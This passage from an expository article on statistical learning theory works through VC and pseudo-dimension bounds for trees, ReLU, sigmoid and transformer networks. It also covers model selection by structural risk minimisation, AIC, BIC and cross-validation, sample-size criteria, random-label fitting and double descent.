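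With several inputs, the tree can also choose which input to split on. Trees with eight leaves have 429 possible shapes. On m examples with ten inputs, each of the seven splits has at most 10(m + 1) distinguishable versions. A leaf containing j examples can produce at most j + 1 patterns of "above" and "below", so the eight leaves together produce at most (1 + m/8)⁸. Shattering m points therefore requires

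2ᵐ ≤ 429 · (10(m + 1))⁷ · (1 + m/8)⁸,

which fails from m = 111 onwards. The dimension is thus between 15, which the tree reaches by using only one input, and 110.

The next table converts these dimensions into sample sizes for a generalisation gap of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. It uses the bound from the contraction lemma and assumes that labels and clipped predictions lie between 0 and 1.

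| Model on ten inputs | Dimension | Examples | Relative to linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11 | 96,100 | 1 |
| Quadratic | 66 | 547,200 | 5.7 |
| Additive cubic splines, five knots each | 81 | 669,100 | 7.0 |
| Tree with eight leaves | at most 110 | 904,400 | 9.4 |
| Cubic | 286 | 2.33 million | 24 |

The cubic has 26 times the dimension of the linear model and needs 24 times as many examples. For models that are linear in their coefficients, this ratio is more reliable than the sample sizes. The excess risk of least squares is about σ²k/n when the number of examples n is much larger than the number of coefficients k. By that estimate, the cubic needs 26 times as many examples as the linear model, close to the 24 above, although both sample sizes are far smaller. The ratio for the tree is less certain. If its true dimension were 15, about 129,400 examples would be enough, only a third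 more than the linear model needs.

### Counting the sign patterns of a ReLU network

Dudley's theorem does not apply when a model multiplies its coefficients together, as a network with several layers does. The usual substitute is a lemma that goes back to Hugh Warren in 1968. It states that m polynomials of degree at most D in W variables can produce at most

2·(2emD/W)ᵂ

combinations of signs, provided m is at least W. The variables here are the model's coefficients, and each example supplies one polynomial.

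*Lower and Upper Bounds on the VC-Dimension of Tensor Network Models* (Khavari and Rabusseau, 2021) applies the lemma to linear models whose coefficients are products of a few numbers. With ten inputs, an unrestricted linear model that uses every product of distinct inputs, including the empty product, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coefficients and the same dimension. Restricting it to functions of the form (a₁ + b₁x₁)·(a₂ + b₂x₂)·…·(a₁₀ + b₁₀x₁₀) leaves 20 parameters. The output is a polynomial of degree 10 in these parameters, so shattering m points requires 2ᵐ ≤ 2(em)²⁰, and the dimension is at most 179. The paper also shows that, for models of this single-product kind, the general upper bound is too high by at most a logarithmic factor.

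Warren's lemma is better for orders of growth than for exact numbers. For a linear model with 11 coefficients, it gives a limit of 52 instead of 11.

The output of a ReLU network is a polynomial in the weights within certain regions of weight space, but the polynomial can differ between regions. For example, the network w₂·max(0, w₁x) has outputs w₁w₂ and 0 at the inputs x = 1 and x = −1 if w₁ is positive, and 0 and −w₁w₂ if w₁ is negative. The line w₁ = 0 divides the weight space into two regions, and in each region both outputs are polynomials of degree at most 2.

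For a larger network, Bartlett and colleagues construct the regions one layer at a time:

1. In the first layer, the sum entering each unit is linear in the weights for every example. Warren's lemma limits the number of ways in which these sums can be positive or negative. Each way defines a region in which every first-layer unit is either off or linear for each example.
2. Within such a region, the sums entering the second layer are polynomials of degree 2. Their signs divide the region further.
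3. The degree rises by one with each layer, so within each final region the output is a polynomial of degree at most L. A last use of the lemma counts its signs.

Multiplying the counts bounds the number of patterns. At each layer, the exponent in the lemma is the number of weights up to that layer, so the exponents add up to at most WL. Shattering m points requires 2ᵐ patterns, so taking logarithms shows that m is at most of order WL·log W.

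In the exact sum of exponents, weights near the input count more because they affect every later layer. A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and one output has 110 + 110 + 11 = 231 weights. The first 110 count three times, the next 110 twice and the last 11 once, for a total of 561. The explicit bound of Bartlett and colleagues multiplies this total by about 11.4, so the VC dimension is at most about 6,390.

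In a threshold network, each unit outputs only 0 or 1, so within a region, the sums entering a layer depend only on that layer's weights. Each weight therefore counts once, and the bound becomes W·log W, which does not depend on depth. For activations made of curved polynomial pieces, the degree grows much faster from layer to layer, and the best upper bound in terms of depth is of order WL² + WL·log W.

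### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

The lower bound for ReLU networks uses a technique called bit extraction. A single weight can store many labels in its binary digits, and a deep network can read out any one of them. Suppose 1,000 weights each store ten binary digits. An input specifies a weight and a digit position, and the network returns that digit. Because the digits can take any values, the network can produce every labelling of the 10,000 possible inputs.

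The construction uses 53 layers and 1,322 weights when it reads one digit at a time. Bartlett and colleagues improve on this by extracting several digits at once. Extracting two at a time takes 28 layers and 1,332 weights, which nearly halves the depth and adds only 10 weights. Choosing the best number of digits to extract at once gives a VC dimension of order WL·log(W/L) for a network with W weights and L layers. The best earlier lower bounds were of order WL and W·log W.

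They also show that bit extraction cannot give a higher order. As a number runs through all m-digit binary values, its last digit changes 2ᵐ − 1 times. A ReLU network with one input computes a piecewise linear function with at most (CW/L)ᴸ pieces, for some constant C. The network can therefore extract the last digit only if m is at most of order L·log(W/L). In most practical networks, L is far smaller than W, so the upper and lower bounds have the same order.

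The construction needs weights with enough digits. With 32 bits per weight, there are at most 2³²ᵂ distinct networks, by the earlier argument from stored bits, so the dimension is at most 32W at any depth. For the network with 231 weights, this bound is 7,392, slightly more than the one from Warren's lemma. For much deeper networks, counting bits gives the smaller bound.

### From VC dimension to pseudo-dimension

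These network bounds limit the VC dimension of the classifier that indicates whether the network's output is positive. Regression needs the pseudo-dimension, in which each example has its own height t. The standard approach is to add t as an input, connect it directly to the output unit with weight −1, and check whether f(x) − t is positive. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022) uses this *augmented network*, which has one more input, one more weight and the same depth. Its VC dimension is an upper bound on the original network's pseudo-dimension. The proof of the VC bounds still works because subtracting a fixed height from a polynomial does not raise its degree.

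The extra weight hardly changes the numbers. For the network with 231 weights, it raises the limit from about 6,390 to 6,405, and the contraction bound then requires about 51.4 million examples, 534 times as many as for the linear model.

The VC dimension and pseudo-dimension of a fixed architecture can differ, although Bartlett and colleagues write that they are equal. A network with one input and one ReLU unit computes a·max(0, wx + b) + c. This function never both rises and falls, so the classifier cannot label three successive points 1, 0, 1, and its VC dimension is 2. The pseudo-dimension is at least 3, because the function can pass above or below the heights 1, 2 and 3 at x = 1, 2 and 3 in all eight combinations. For example, a function that stays at 1.5 until x = 2 and then rises steeply is above, below and above the three heights. One that rises from 0 to 2.5 between x = 1 and x =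 2 and then stays level is below, above and below. The orders of growth in the table do not change, because the augmented network already accounts for the difference.

### Sigmoid networks

For sigmoid units, no finite division of the weights makes the output polynomial. The theorem that Jiao and colleagues quote counts the steps of the calculation instead. If a model with W weights computes its answer in t steps, of which q evaluate an exponential, its VC dimension is at most

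(W(q + 1))² + 11·W(q + 1)·(t + log₂(9W(q + 1))).

A sigmoid network evaluates one exponential per unit, so its limit is of order W²U². With sigmoids in place of the ReLU units, the example network uses 20 exponentials and about 500 steps. Its limit is then about 51 million, roughly 8,000 times as high as for ReLU.

A sigmoid network may not actually need 8,000 times as many examples. Jiao and colleagues note that the best upper and lower bounds for models with exponentials are far apart, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The sigmoid network's dimension is finite, but a smooth activation function does not guarantee this. A network with a single sine unit has infinite dimension, by the construction in the first section.

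### Transformers

In an attention step, each position computes a score for every position it can attend to and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. Standard transformers use *softmax* weights, which are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. *Hard attention* puts all the weight on the position with the highest score, or divides it among any positions tied for it.

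Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer classifier with hard attention has VC dimension of at most order LW·log(TW). Their proof extends the count for ReLU networks. Once the ranking of the scores is fixed, attention selects fixed positions, and the output is again polynomial in the weights. The ranking depends on the signs of the differences between pairs of scores, which are also polynomials. For N input sequences, this adds at most order NWT³ polynomials per layer. The bound from Warren's lemma depends on the logarithm of their number, so T³ contributes only 3·log T.

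Sequence length therefore has little effect on the bound. For a model with a million weights, lengthening the input from 1,000 positions to a million raises log(TW) by one third.

Yang and colleagues prove the lower bound of order LW·log(TW/L) by constructing a transformer that looks up labels in its own input. With T = 1,025 positions, the sequence can hold all 1,024 combinations of ten labels, so an attention step that selects one position fixes ten labels at once. Repeating the lookup across layers and groups of weights produces the factor LW. An earlier lower bound grew only as log T, which left open whether sequence length multiplies the number of weights or adds to it.

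If transformers generate T′ intermediate tokens before answering and the training data include all of these tokens, the same bounds hold with T + T′ in place of T. The data requirement therefore again grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Choosing any model that reproduces every step of the training data is enough to achieve the upper bound.

Yang and colleagues exclude softmax because it can imitate a sigmoid unit, which brings back the difficulty with exponentials. Their theorem covers yes-or-no outputs, but subtracting a height from the final sum extends the count to numerical predictions by a transformer with hard attention.

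For regression with softmax attention, Jiao and colleagues apply the theorem about exponentials. With H attention heads in each layer, the model evaluates on the order of LHT² exponentials, so its pseudo-dimension is at most of order W²H²L² for fixed T. If T varies, the exponentials alone contribute a factor of T⁴ to the bound, compared with log T for hard attention.

The quadratic growth in W slows the guaranteed rate of learning. Suppose the input sequence contains D numbers in total and the target function has limited slope. A transformer with W weights can approximate the function with a squared error of order W^(−2/D), while the estimation error is of order the dimension divided by n. If the dimension grows as W, the best choice of W gives an excess risk of order n^(−2/(D + 2)), which is the optimal rate. If the dimension grows as W², the rate falls to n^(−1/(D + 1)). For D = 10, halving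 the excess risk takes 64 times as many examples at the first rate and 2,048 times as many at the second. Jiao and colleagues attribute the slower rate to their upper bound on the dimension and leave open whether a better bound exists.

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove that softmax transformers have finite pseudo-dimension with ReLU units or the smooth alternatives GELU and SiLU. Their proof uses results from mathematical logic that give no numerical bound on the pseudo-dimension. They need only finiteness to show that a large transformer trained on sufficiently many regression problems can solve a new one from n examples in its prompt, with error that falls at the best possible rate in n for the new problem's smoothness. The theorem does not specify how many training problems are sufficient.

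### When a richer model overtakes a simpler one

A small dimension guarantees that a model needs little data to get close to the best predictor in its class, but that predictor may be poor. For example, let ten inputs be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let y equal x₁² plus noise of variance 1. As in the first section, the best linear predictor has an approximation error of about 0.0056. The quadratic and cubic classes both contain the true function, so their approximation error is zero.

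With σ² = 1, the excess risk is about k/n. The table gives each fitted model's approximate risk above the noise, in thousandths.

| Examples n | Linear, k = 11 | Quadratic, k = 66 | Cubic, k = 286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7.8 | 13 | 57 |
| 9,900 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 29 |
| 20,000 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 14 |
| 49,500 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The linear model is the best of the three until about 9,900 examples, when the quadratic overtakes it. The cubic overtakes the linear model at about 49,500 examples but never catches up with the quadratic, because it has to estimate 220 more coefficients whose true values are all zero. Beyond 49,500 examples, more data barely help the linear model because nearly all of its remaining error is approximation error.

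In general, a model with k₂ coefficients overtakes one with k₁ at about

n = σ²·(k₂ − k₁)/Δ,

where Δ is the reduction in approximation error. Less noise makes the richer model worthwhile sooner. With a noise variance of 0.1, the quadratic would overtake the linear model at about 1,000 examples. If the true function were linear, Δ would be zero and the linear model would stay ahead at every sample size.

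A model family with a larger dimension can still have an approximation error. An eight-leaf tree that divides the range of x₁ into equal steps has an approximation error of about 0.0017. This is less than a third of the linear model's, but more data cannot remove it because the steps cannot follow the curve exactly.

Achour and colleagues prove that for any class with pseudo-dimension P, some function of D inputs with limited slope is at least order P^(−1/D) away from every member of the class, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten inputs, multiplying the pseudo-dimension by 1,000 can therefore only about halve the distance to the hardest target. Earlier proofs covered the largest error at any input, and this one also covers averages such as the root-mean-square error.

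Depth involves the same trade-off. For ReLU networks, the lower limit on the distance is of order (LW)^(−1/D), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Achour and colleagues cite carefully designed networks that reach this limit. With two inputs, making a network ten times as deep without adding weights can reduce the distance to the hardest target by a factor of about three, but the VC bound then requires roughly ten times as many examples.

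## Can the bounds choose a model or plan a sample in practice?

The sample size at which a richer model becomes more accurate than a simpler one depends on the noise and the approximation errors, which an analyst usually doesn't know. A VC bound depends only on the training error, the sample size and the VC dimension, so the analyst can calculate it for every candidate model and choose the model with the lowest bound. With the constants from the proofs, this method tends to select models that are much too simple. The version used in practice has smaller constants and leads to better choices, but its bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

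### Structural risk minimisation

*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) traces the method, *structural risk minimisation* (SRM), to a 1974 work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The analyst arranges the model classes so that each contains the one before, as with polynomials of increasing degree, and uses ERM to find the best-fitting predictor in each class. As the classes grow, the training error falls and the complexity term rises. The analyst then chooses the predictor with the smallest sum of the two.

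The guarantee has to cover every class in the sequence. With 20 classes, the union bound ensures this if each class's bound has a failure probability of δ/20. For d = 10, n = 20,630 and δ = 0.05, this raises the confidence term from 0.0085 to 0.0120. For an infinite sequence, the j-th class can have a failure probability of δ/(j(j + 1)), because these probabilities add up to δ.

*Model Selection and Error Estimation* explains that SRM balances the approximation error against an upper bound on the estimation error that holds for every distribution. If that bound is far above the actual estimation error, SRM chooses too simple a class. Suppose labels lie between 0 and 1, the noise variance is 0.04, and the best quadratic in ten inputs has a risk 0.0056 lower than the best linear function. By the formula at the end of the previous section, the quadratic becomes the better choice at about 400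 examples. But with the bound from the contraction lemma, SRM selects the linear model until there are about 83 million examples, because until then the quadratic's complexity term exceeds the linear model's by more than 0.0056.

*Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting* (2012) recommends SRM because it targets the prediction risk directly and needs no likelihood or large-sample approximation. It also notes that ridge regression and the lasso, which penalise large weights, implicitly have the same structure, since each penalty strength corresponds to a different class. However, minimising an upper bound minimises the risk only if the bound exceeds the risk by similar amounts in every class, and in the example above it does not.

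One remedy is to base the penalty on the data. For instance, an analyst can compute the Rademacher complexity on the actual inputs instead of allowing for the worst distribution. Local Rademacher complexities reduce the penalty further, but *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* notes that even these penalties are larger than the ideal one and contain several unknown constants.

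### A bound with convenient constants

Cherkassky, Shao and colleagues (1999), in *Model complexity control for regression using VC generalization bounds*, took a different route. They kept the form of Vapnik's bound for unbounded losses, which divides the training error by a number below 1, and simplified its constants. With r = d/n, the estimated risk is

R̂(f) / (1 − √(r − r·ln r + ln n/(2n))).

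If the square root is 1 or more, the estimate is infinite and the analyst rejects the model. For models that are linear in their coefficients, d is the number of coefficients rather than the dimension of the loss class, which is larger.

The rigorous bound has aτ√E in place of the square root, where E = (a₁/n)·[d(ln(a₂n/d) + 1) − ln(δ/4)]. The table shows the substitutions that turn one into the other.

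| Quantity | Rigorous bound | Practical formula |
|---|---|---|
| aτ, which allows for the tails of the loss | about 3.2 for Gaussian errors | 1 |
| a₁ | 4 | 1 |
| a₂ | 2 | 1 |
| δ | the analyst's choice | 4/√n |

With a₁ = a₂ = 1, the part of E that contains d becomes r − r·ln r. With δ = 4/√n, the term −ln(δ/4) becomes ½·ln n, which gives ln n/(2n) after division by n. Setting δ this way leaves one less value to choose, but it gives low confidence for small samples. The allowed failure probability is 100 per cent at n = 16 and 40 per cent at n = 100, and it falls to 5 per cent only at n = 6,400.

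No proof supports the other three substitutions. Lee and Cherkassky defend smaller constants by arguing that the worst-case values correspond to heavy-tailed distributions and are too loose for real data. For classification, they suggest a₁ = 3 instead of 1. The constants are tuned to the type of problem, so the formula is better understood as an estimate whose form comes from a theorem. Cherkassky (2002), in *Model complexity control and statistical learning theory*, argues more generally that VC theory is a useful framework even where its technical results do not apply directly.

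The next table compares the resulting multiples of the training error for d = 10. Akaike's *final prediction error*, a classical estimate, multiplies the training error by (1 + r)/(1 − r), the ratio of the average errors in the first section's least-squares formulas. For Gaussian inputs and a correct linear model without an intercept, the ratio of expected risk to expected training error is exactly (1 + d/(n − d − 1))/(1 − r). The last column repeats the rigorous bound for Gaussian errors at 95 per cent confidence.

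| Examples n | Practical formula | Akaike | Exact, Gaussian inputs | Rigorous bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.67 | 2.00 | 2.29 | no guarantee |
| 100 | 2.47 | 1.22 | 1.24 | no guarantee |
| 1,000 | 1.32 | 1.02 | 1.02 | no guarantee |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 1.002 | 1.002 | 2.59 |

The practical formula is well above the true average ratio in every row, so it is too pessimistic as a forecast of the risk. Its multiple falls to 1.5 at about 460 examples, or 46 per coefficient, whereas Akaike's formula reaches 1.5 at 50 examples. Akaike's formula is nearly exact for large samples but too low for small ones. *Model Selection for Small Sample Regression* (Chapelle, Vapnik and Bengio, 2002) addresses this small-sample error with a penalty that estimates the ratio from the expected eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix.

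### Choosing the degree of a polynomial

A formula that overstates the risk can still rank models well. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, and y equals sin²(2πx) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table gives approximate average errors for polynomials fitted to 100 examples, treating the approximation error as extra noise. It leaves out odd degrees because the curve is symmetric about x = ½, so raising the degree from even to the next odd number does not improve the approximation.

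| Degree | Coefficients | Training error | Practical formula's estimate | Error on fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.153 | 0.254 | 0.163 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.084 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.039 | 0.084 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.036 | 0.086 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.036 | 0.092 | 0.044 |

The estimates are almost twice the actual errors, but they lead to degree 6, whose error is only about 4 per cent above that of the best choice, degree 8. With 30 examples the formula again leads to degree 6, which is then practically as good as degree 8.

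Cherkassky and Ma (2003), in *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression*, ran experiments of this kind, with sin²(2πx) among the targets. They used samples of 30 and 100 examples, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 100 repetitions. They compared SRM, using the practical formula, with the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For models with k coefficients, AIC selects the one with the lowest n·ln R̂ + 2k, and BIC the one with the lowest n·ln R̂ + k·ln n. The comparison covered linear estimators, subset selection and nearest-neighbour regression. SRM outperformed AIC on all the data sets and performed about as well as BIC.

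The size of the penalties helps explain this result. Adding a coefficient never raises the training error of least squares, so each criterion in effect sets how far training error must fall to justify adding one.

| Step | AIC | BIC | Practical formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 coefficients, n = 30 | 6.4% | 10.7% | 13.8% |
| 10 to 11 coefficients, n = 100 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 10 to 11 coefficients, n = 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.40% |

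With 100 examples, BIC and the practical formula set almost the same threshold for including an eleventh coefficient. If its true value is zero, each includes it in about 4 per cent of samples, compared with 18 per cent for AIC. With 10,000 examples the two no longer agree, and the practical formula rejects a coefficient even if its estimate is six standard errors from zero. Experiments with 30 and 100 examples therefore provide little support for using the formula on large data sets.

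### The dispute over nearest neighbours

Cherkassky and Ma were responding to *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2001), a textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman. AIC had performed better than SRM in the textbook's simulations. Cherkassky and Ma attribute the conflicting results mainly to a loose interpretation and application of SRM.

Much of the disagreement concerns *k-nearest-neighbour regression*, which predicts the average label of the k training examples closest to a new input. This method has no coefficients to count, so statisticians usually set its complexity at n/k, as if each group of k neighbours had its own constant. Cherkassky and Ma propose n^(4/5)/k instead. With 100 examples and k = 5, the usual complexity is 20 and theirs is 8, so the practical formula multiplies the training error by 3.8 and 2.2 respectively.

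Neither number is a VC dimension, because with k = 1 the method can reproduce any labels on any set of distinct inputs, which makes its VC dimension infinite. The proposed measure also fails at k = 1, where the training error is zero. At n = 100 the multiple is about 8.9, so the product is zero and SRM would always select a single neighbour unless the analyst excluded it. The usual measure avoids this problem because it makes the multiple infinite.

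Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2003) replied in *Note on "Comparison of Model Selection for Regression"*, conceding that they had apparently not applied SRM in the best way and that their original simulation contained "careless errors". After correcting the errors, they changed their verdict from "SRM performs poorly overall" to "the performance of SRM is mixed", but did not accept that SRM was superior. For nearest neighbours, the comparison depends on a complexity measure that each side chose without a proof, so it provides little evidence about VC theory itself. The results for linear models are more informative because the VC dimension of those models is known.

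### Measuring the dimension by experiment

For many models, nobody can calculate the dimension. Vapnik, Esther Levin and Yann LeCun proposed in 1994 to estimate it for classifiers by measuring how far the error rates on two samples can be driven apart. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, describe the procedure:

1. Generate 2n labeled examples and split them into two halves.
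2. Reverse every label in the second half.
3. Train the classifier on all 2n examples together.
4. Restore the correct labels and calculate the difference between the error rates on the two halves.
5. Repeat this many times for several values of n, and average the differences for each n.
6. Find the dimension d for which a theoretical curve best fits these averages.

Reversing the labels on the second half of the data turns ordinary training into a search for the largest gap between the error rates on the two halves. A classifier with error rate e on the second half's original labels has error rate 1 − e on the reversed ones, so minimising the total error means making the error on the original labels low in the first half and high in the second.

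The theoretical curve depends only on n/d. For a dimension of 11, it gives an average gap of 0.72 with 11 examples in each half and 0.19 with 110. A measured gap of 0.27 with 110 examples would indicate a dimension of about 20. Vapnik and colleagues chose two of the curve's constants numerically, so using the curve for a new kind of classifier assumes the same constants apply. In their tests, the method recovered the known dimension of linear classifiers.

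The estimate varies from one simulation to the next, so an analyst cannot insert it into a VC bound without adjustment. McDonald and colleagues prove a limit on the estimate's error, so the analyst can add a safety margin to the dimension and a small amount to the failure probability. The constants in their theorem are large. Near dimension 11, with 110 examples in each half, raising the dimension by one changes the expected gap by about 0.01. At that sensitivity, guaranteeing with 95 per cent confidence that the estimate is within one of the true dimension would take about two billion training runs.

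Mpoudeu and Clarke (2019), in *Model Selection via the VC Dimension*, adapt the idea to regression, where there are no two-valued labels to reverse. They draw 2n examples from the data with replacement, split them in half and fit a model to each half. They then calculate each model's squared errors on the other half and sort these errors into ten intervals. The differences between the two models, averaged over repeated draws and added up over the intervals, take the place of the gap. To these values they fit the curve

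c·√((d/n)·ln(2en/d)),

where both c and d are free. Finally, they select the model whose number of terms is closest to its estimated dimension.

In one simulation with 70 explanatory variables and 700 examples, the estimate for the correct model was about 61. With 2,000 examples and better-chosen values of n, it was about 70. In these simulations, two versions of SRM based on VC bounds routinely selected models that were too small.

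The fitted constant c makes the estimate unstable, because raising c has almost the same effect on the curve as raising d. For n between 100 and 700, the curves for dimensions 35 and 70 stay within about 3 per cent of each other once c is adjusted. Small errors in the measured differences can therefore change the estimate considerably. Mpoudeu and Clarke report that the choice of n values matters and recommend at least 12 to 15 examples per variable. They tested only linear models, whose dimension is already known.

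Their analysis of 2,912 wheat-yield observations raises a more basic doubt, because the procedure did not measure the dimension of the class. The estimate was 13 or 14 for every model they tried, from one term to fifteen, although the VC dimension of a class of linear models depends on the number of terms and not on the data. They chose the model with 14 terms and called it the only reasonable one. AIC, BIC and cross-validation all selected a single term, and the 14-term model's cross-validation error was about 0.6 per cent higher than the one-term model's. The procedure may still be useful for selecting models.

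### Held-out data and cross-validation

An analyst who has data can estimate the risk without using the VC dimension by setting some examples aside. The fitted model does not depend on these held-out examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With M = 1, 150 held-out examples are enough to guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the risk exceeds the test error by at most 0.1. The guarantee holds for any model, including one with infinite VC dimension. The same guarantee for the best of 20 fitted models requires about 300 held-out examples.

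By comparison, the contraction bound requires about 96,100 training examples for the same margin in a linear regression on ten inputs. But the held-out examples only measure the risk, so we can't use their number to work out how many training examples it takes to make the risk low.

*Cross-validation* avoids setting data aside permanently. In the five-fold version, the analyst divides the sample into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The average test error estimates the risk of a model trained on 80 per cent of the sample. For least squares with ten coefficients, 100 examples and Gaussian inputs, this estimate overstates the risk of the final model, which is trained on the full sample, by about 3 per cent.

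Cross-validation can often identify the better of two models even when its estimate of either model's risk is imprecise, because much of the label noise cancels in the comparison. However, the lowest cross-validation error among many candidates is too optimistic, as training error is, because the same data are used to choose the model and to measure its error. To avoid this bias, the analyst must either measure the chosen model's error on examples that played no part in the choice or repeat the whole selection within each fold.

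### Fitted learning curves

A *learning curve* shows how the test error falls as the training set grows. To plan a larger study, an analyst can train on increasingly large parts of a pilot sample, fit a formula such as a + b·n^(−c) to the test errors, and extend the curve to the target error. Here a is the error that remains with unlimited data, and c determines how fast the rest shrinks as n grows.

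Suppose the test errors are 0.060 with 100 examples, 0.050 with 200 and 0.045 with 400. The second drop is half the first, so fitting the curve a + b/n^c, where n is the number of examples, gives c = 1, a = 0.040 and b = 2. A target error of 0.042 then requires 1,000 examples.

The extrapolation is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the last test error were 0.044, the same calculation would give about 560 examples. If it were 0.046, the curve would level off at 0.043 and no sample size would meet the target. Fixing c at 1 can reduce this sensitivity, and theory justifies it because least squares has an excess risk of about σ²k/n. A least-squares fit of a and b then gives about 700 examples for a last error of 0.044 and 1,900 for 0.046. Unlike a VC bound, a learning curve also reflects the actual distribution and training method, but it offers no guarantee beyond the observed sample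 sizes.

### The criteria of Riley and colleagues

For medical prediction models, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, give criteria that an analyst can apply before collecting any data. For a continuous outcome, the analyst needs the number of predictor terms p, not counting the intercept, and the share of the outcome's variance that the model should explain in new data, R². Earlier studies can supply a value for R². The sample must be large enough to meet four conditions:

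- **Little overfitting.** The fitted effects should need to shrink by at most 10 per cent to suit new data. The criterion is 1 + (p − 2)/(n·ln(1 − R²ₐ)) ≥ 0.9, where R²ₐ = R² + p(1 − R²)/(n − 1) is the expected R² on the training data.
- **Little optimism.** R²ₐ should exceed R² by at most 0.05, so n must be at least 1 + 20p(1 − R²).
- **A precise noise level.** The estimated standard deviation of the errors should be within 10 per cent of the true value with 95 per cent confidence, which takes 234 + p examples.
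- **A precise average.** The mean predicted outcome should also be accurate to within 10 per cent.

The table applies the first three conditions to ten predictors.

| Expected R² | Little overfitting | Little optimism | Precise noise level | Minimum n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 664 | 181 | 244 | 664 |
| 0.2 | 313 | 161 | 244 | 313 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 101 | 244 | 244 |

For R² = 0.5, the 244 examples also meet the fourth condition if the outcome's standard deviation is half its mean. A noisier outcome requires more examples, so no fixed number of examples per predictor works. In Riley and colleagues' example, a model of lung function with 25 predictor terms requires 918 people, or about 37 per term.

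These samples are hundreds of times smaller than the 96,100 from the VC bound, mainly because the criteria assume a linear model and control its average behaviour, without guaranteeing a particular error for every distribution. By the formula for Gaussian inputs, least squares with 244 examples and ten coefficients has an expected excess risk of about 4 per cent of the noise variance, so the criteria are a sensible starting point for ordinary regression.

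The value of p must include every term the analyst considers, even those the final model leaves out. With R² = 0.2, starting from 30 candidate terms and keeping the best ten requires about 1,119 examples, compared with 313 for ten terms fixed in advance. VC theory likewise requires the model class to contain every model the method could have chosen.

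## Why can models with more parameters than examples still predict well?

Large neural networks usually have more parameters than training examples, yet many of them predict well. A bound based on the number of parameters is too weak to account for this, because it needs many more examples than parameters. If a class can fit any labels on n examples, its growth function G(n) is 2ⁿ, so the complexity term √(2·ln G(n)/n) is √(2·ln 2), or about 1.18, however large n is. The bound is then above 1, so it guarantees nothing for a loss between 0 and 1.

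### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The table gives the results for a version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters.

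| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True, with random cropping and a penalty on the weights | 100% | 89.05% |
| True, with neither | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

On ImageNet, a similar network fitted 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

The margin of a VC bound depends only on the class, the sample size and the confidence level, so it is the same for random and true labels. The gap between training and test error is about 0.90 with random labels, so the margin must be at least that large, even though the gap with true labels is only 0.14. Restricting the class to functions that training reaches does not help, because training reached functions that fit the random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that these networks lack a simple model class even under this restriction, yet generalise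 well on natural data.

A network need not be very large to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + p weights can fit any real-valued labels on n distinct inputs of p numbers each. One construction projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide. Each hidden unit switches on just before one of the projected points, so the first point activates one unit, the second point two, and so on. The output weights can then be set in that order, each correcting the prediction at its own point without changing the predictions at earlier points. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, this takes 103,072 weights.

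We therefore learn little about future error from a perfect fit. Høgsgaard and colleagues proved that, even without label noise, the worst interpolating method needs on the order of d/ε examples. The explanation must involve which of the many perfect fits a method selects.

### Double descent

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) studies how test error changes as a model grows past the size at which it fits the training data perfectly. One of the paper's models computes fixed random waves of the input and fits only their coefficients, by least squares. When several coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, the method chooses the shortest.

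They trained this model on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. As the number of features grew, the test error first fell and then rose, as in the textbook U-shape. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had no predictive ability. With more features it fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. The limit of infinitely many features, which is kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel, did best. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern *double descent*.

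A network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images, behaved similarly. It has ten outputs, so a perfect fit takes about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. By the same count, a data set with a million examples and 1,000 classes needs about a billion parameters. Many ImageNet models at the time had fewer, so they were still on the classical side of the peak.

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites precursors going back to 1989. Double descent is not universal. Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that test error often keeps falling as the model grows, and sometimes has several peaks.

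### Minimum-norm least squares

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. When the number of coefficients p exceeds the number of examples n, infinitely many coefficient vectors w fit the data exactly. The *minimum-norm* solution is the shortest of them. Gradient descent on the squared loss finds this solution if w starts at zero, because each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs, so w stays in their span.

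Let the inputs be independent standard Gaussians, let the noise have variance σ², and let r² be the squared length of the true coefficient vector. The expected excess risk is

- σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p < n − 1;
- r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p > n + 1.

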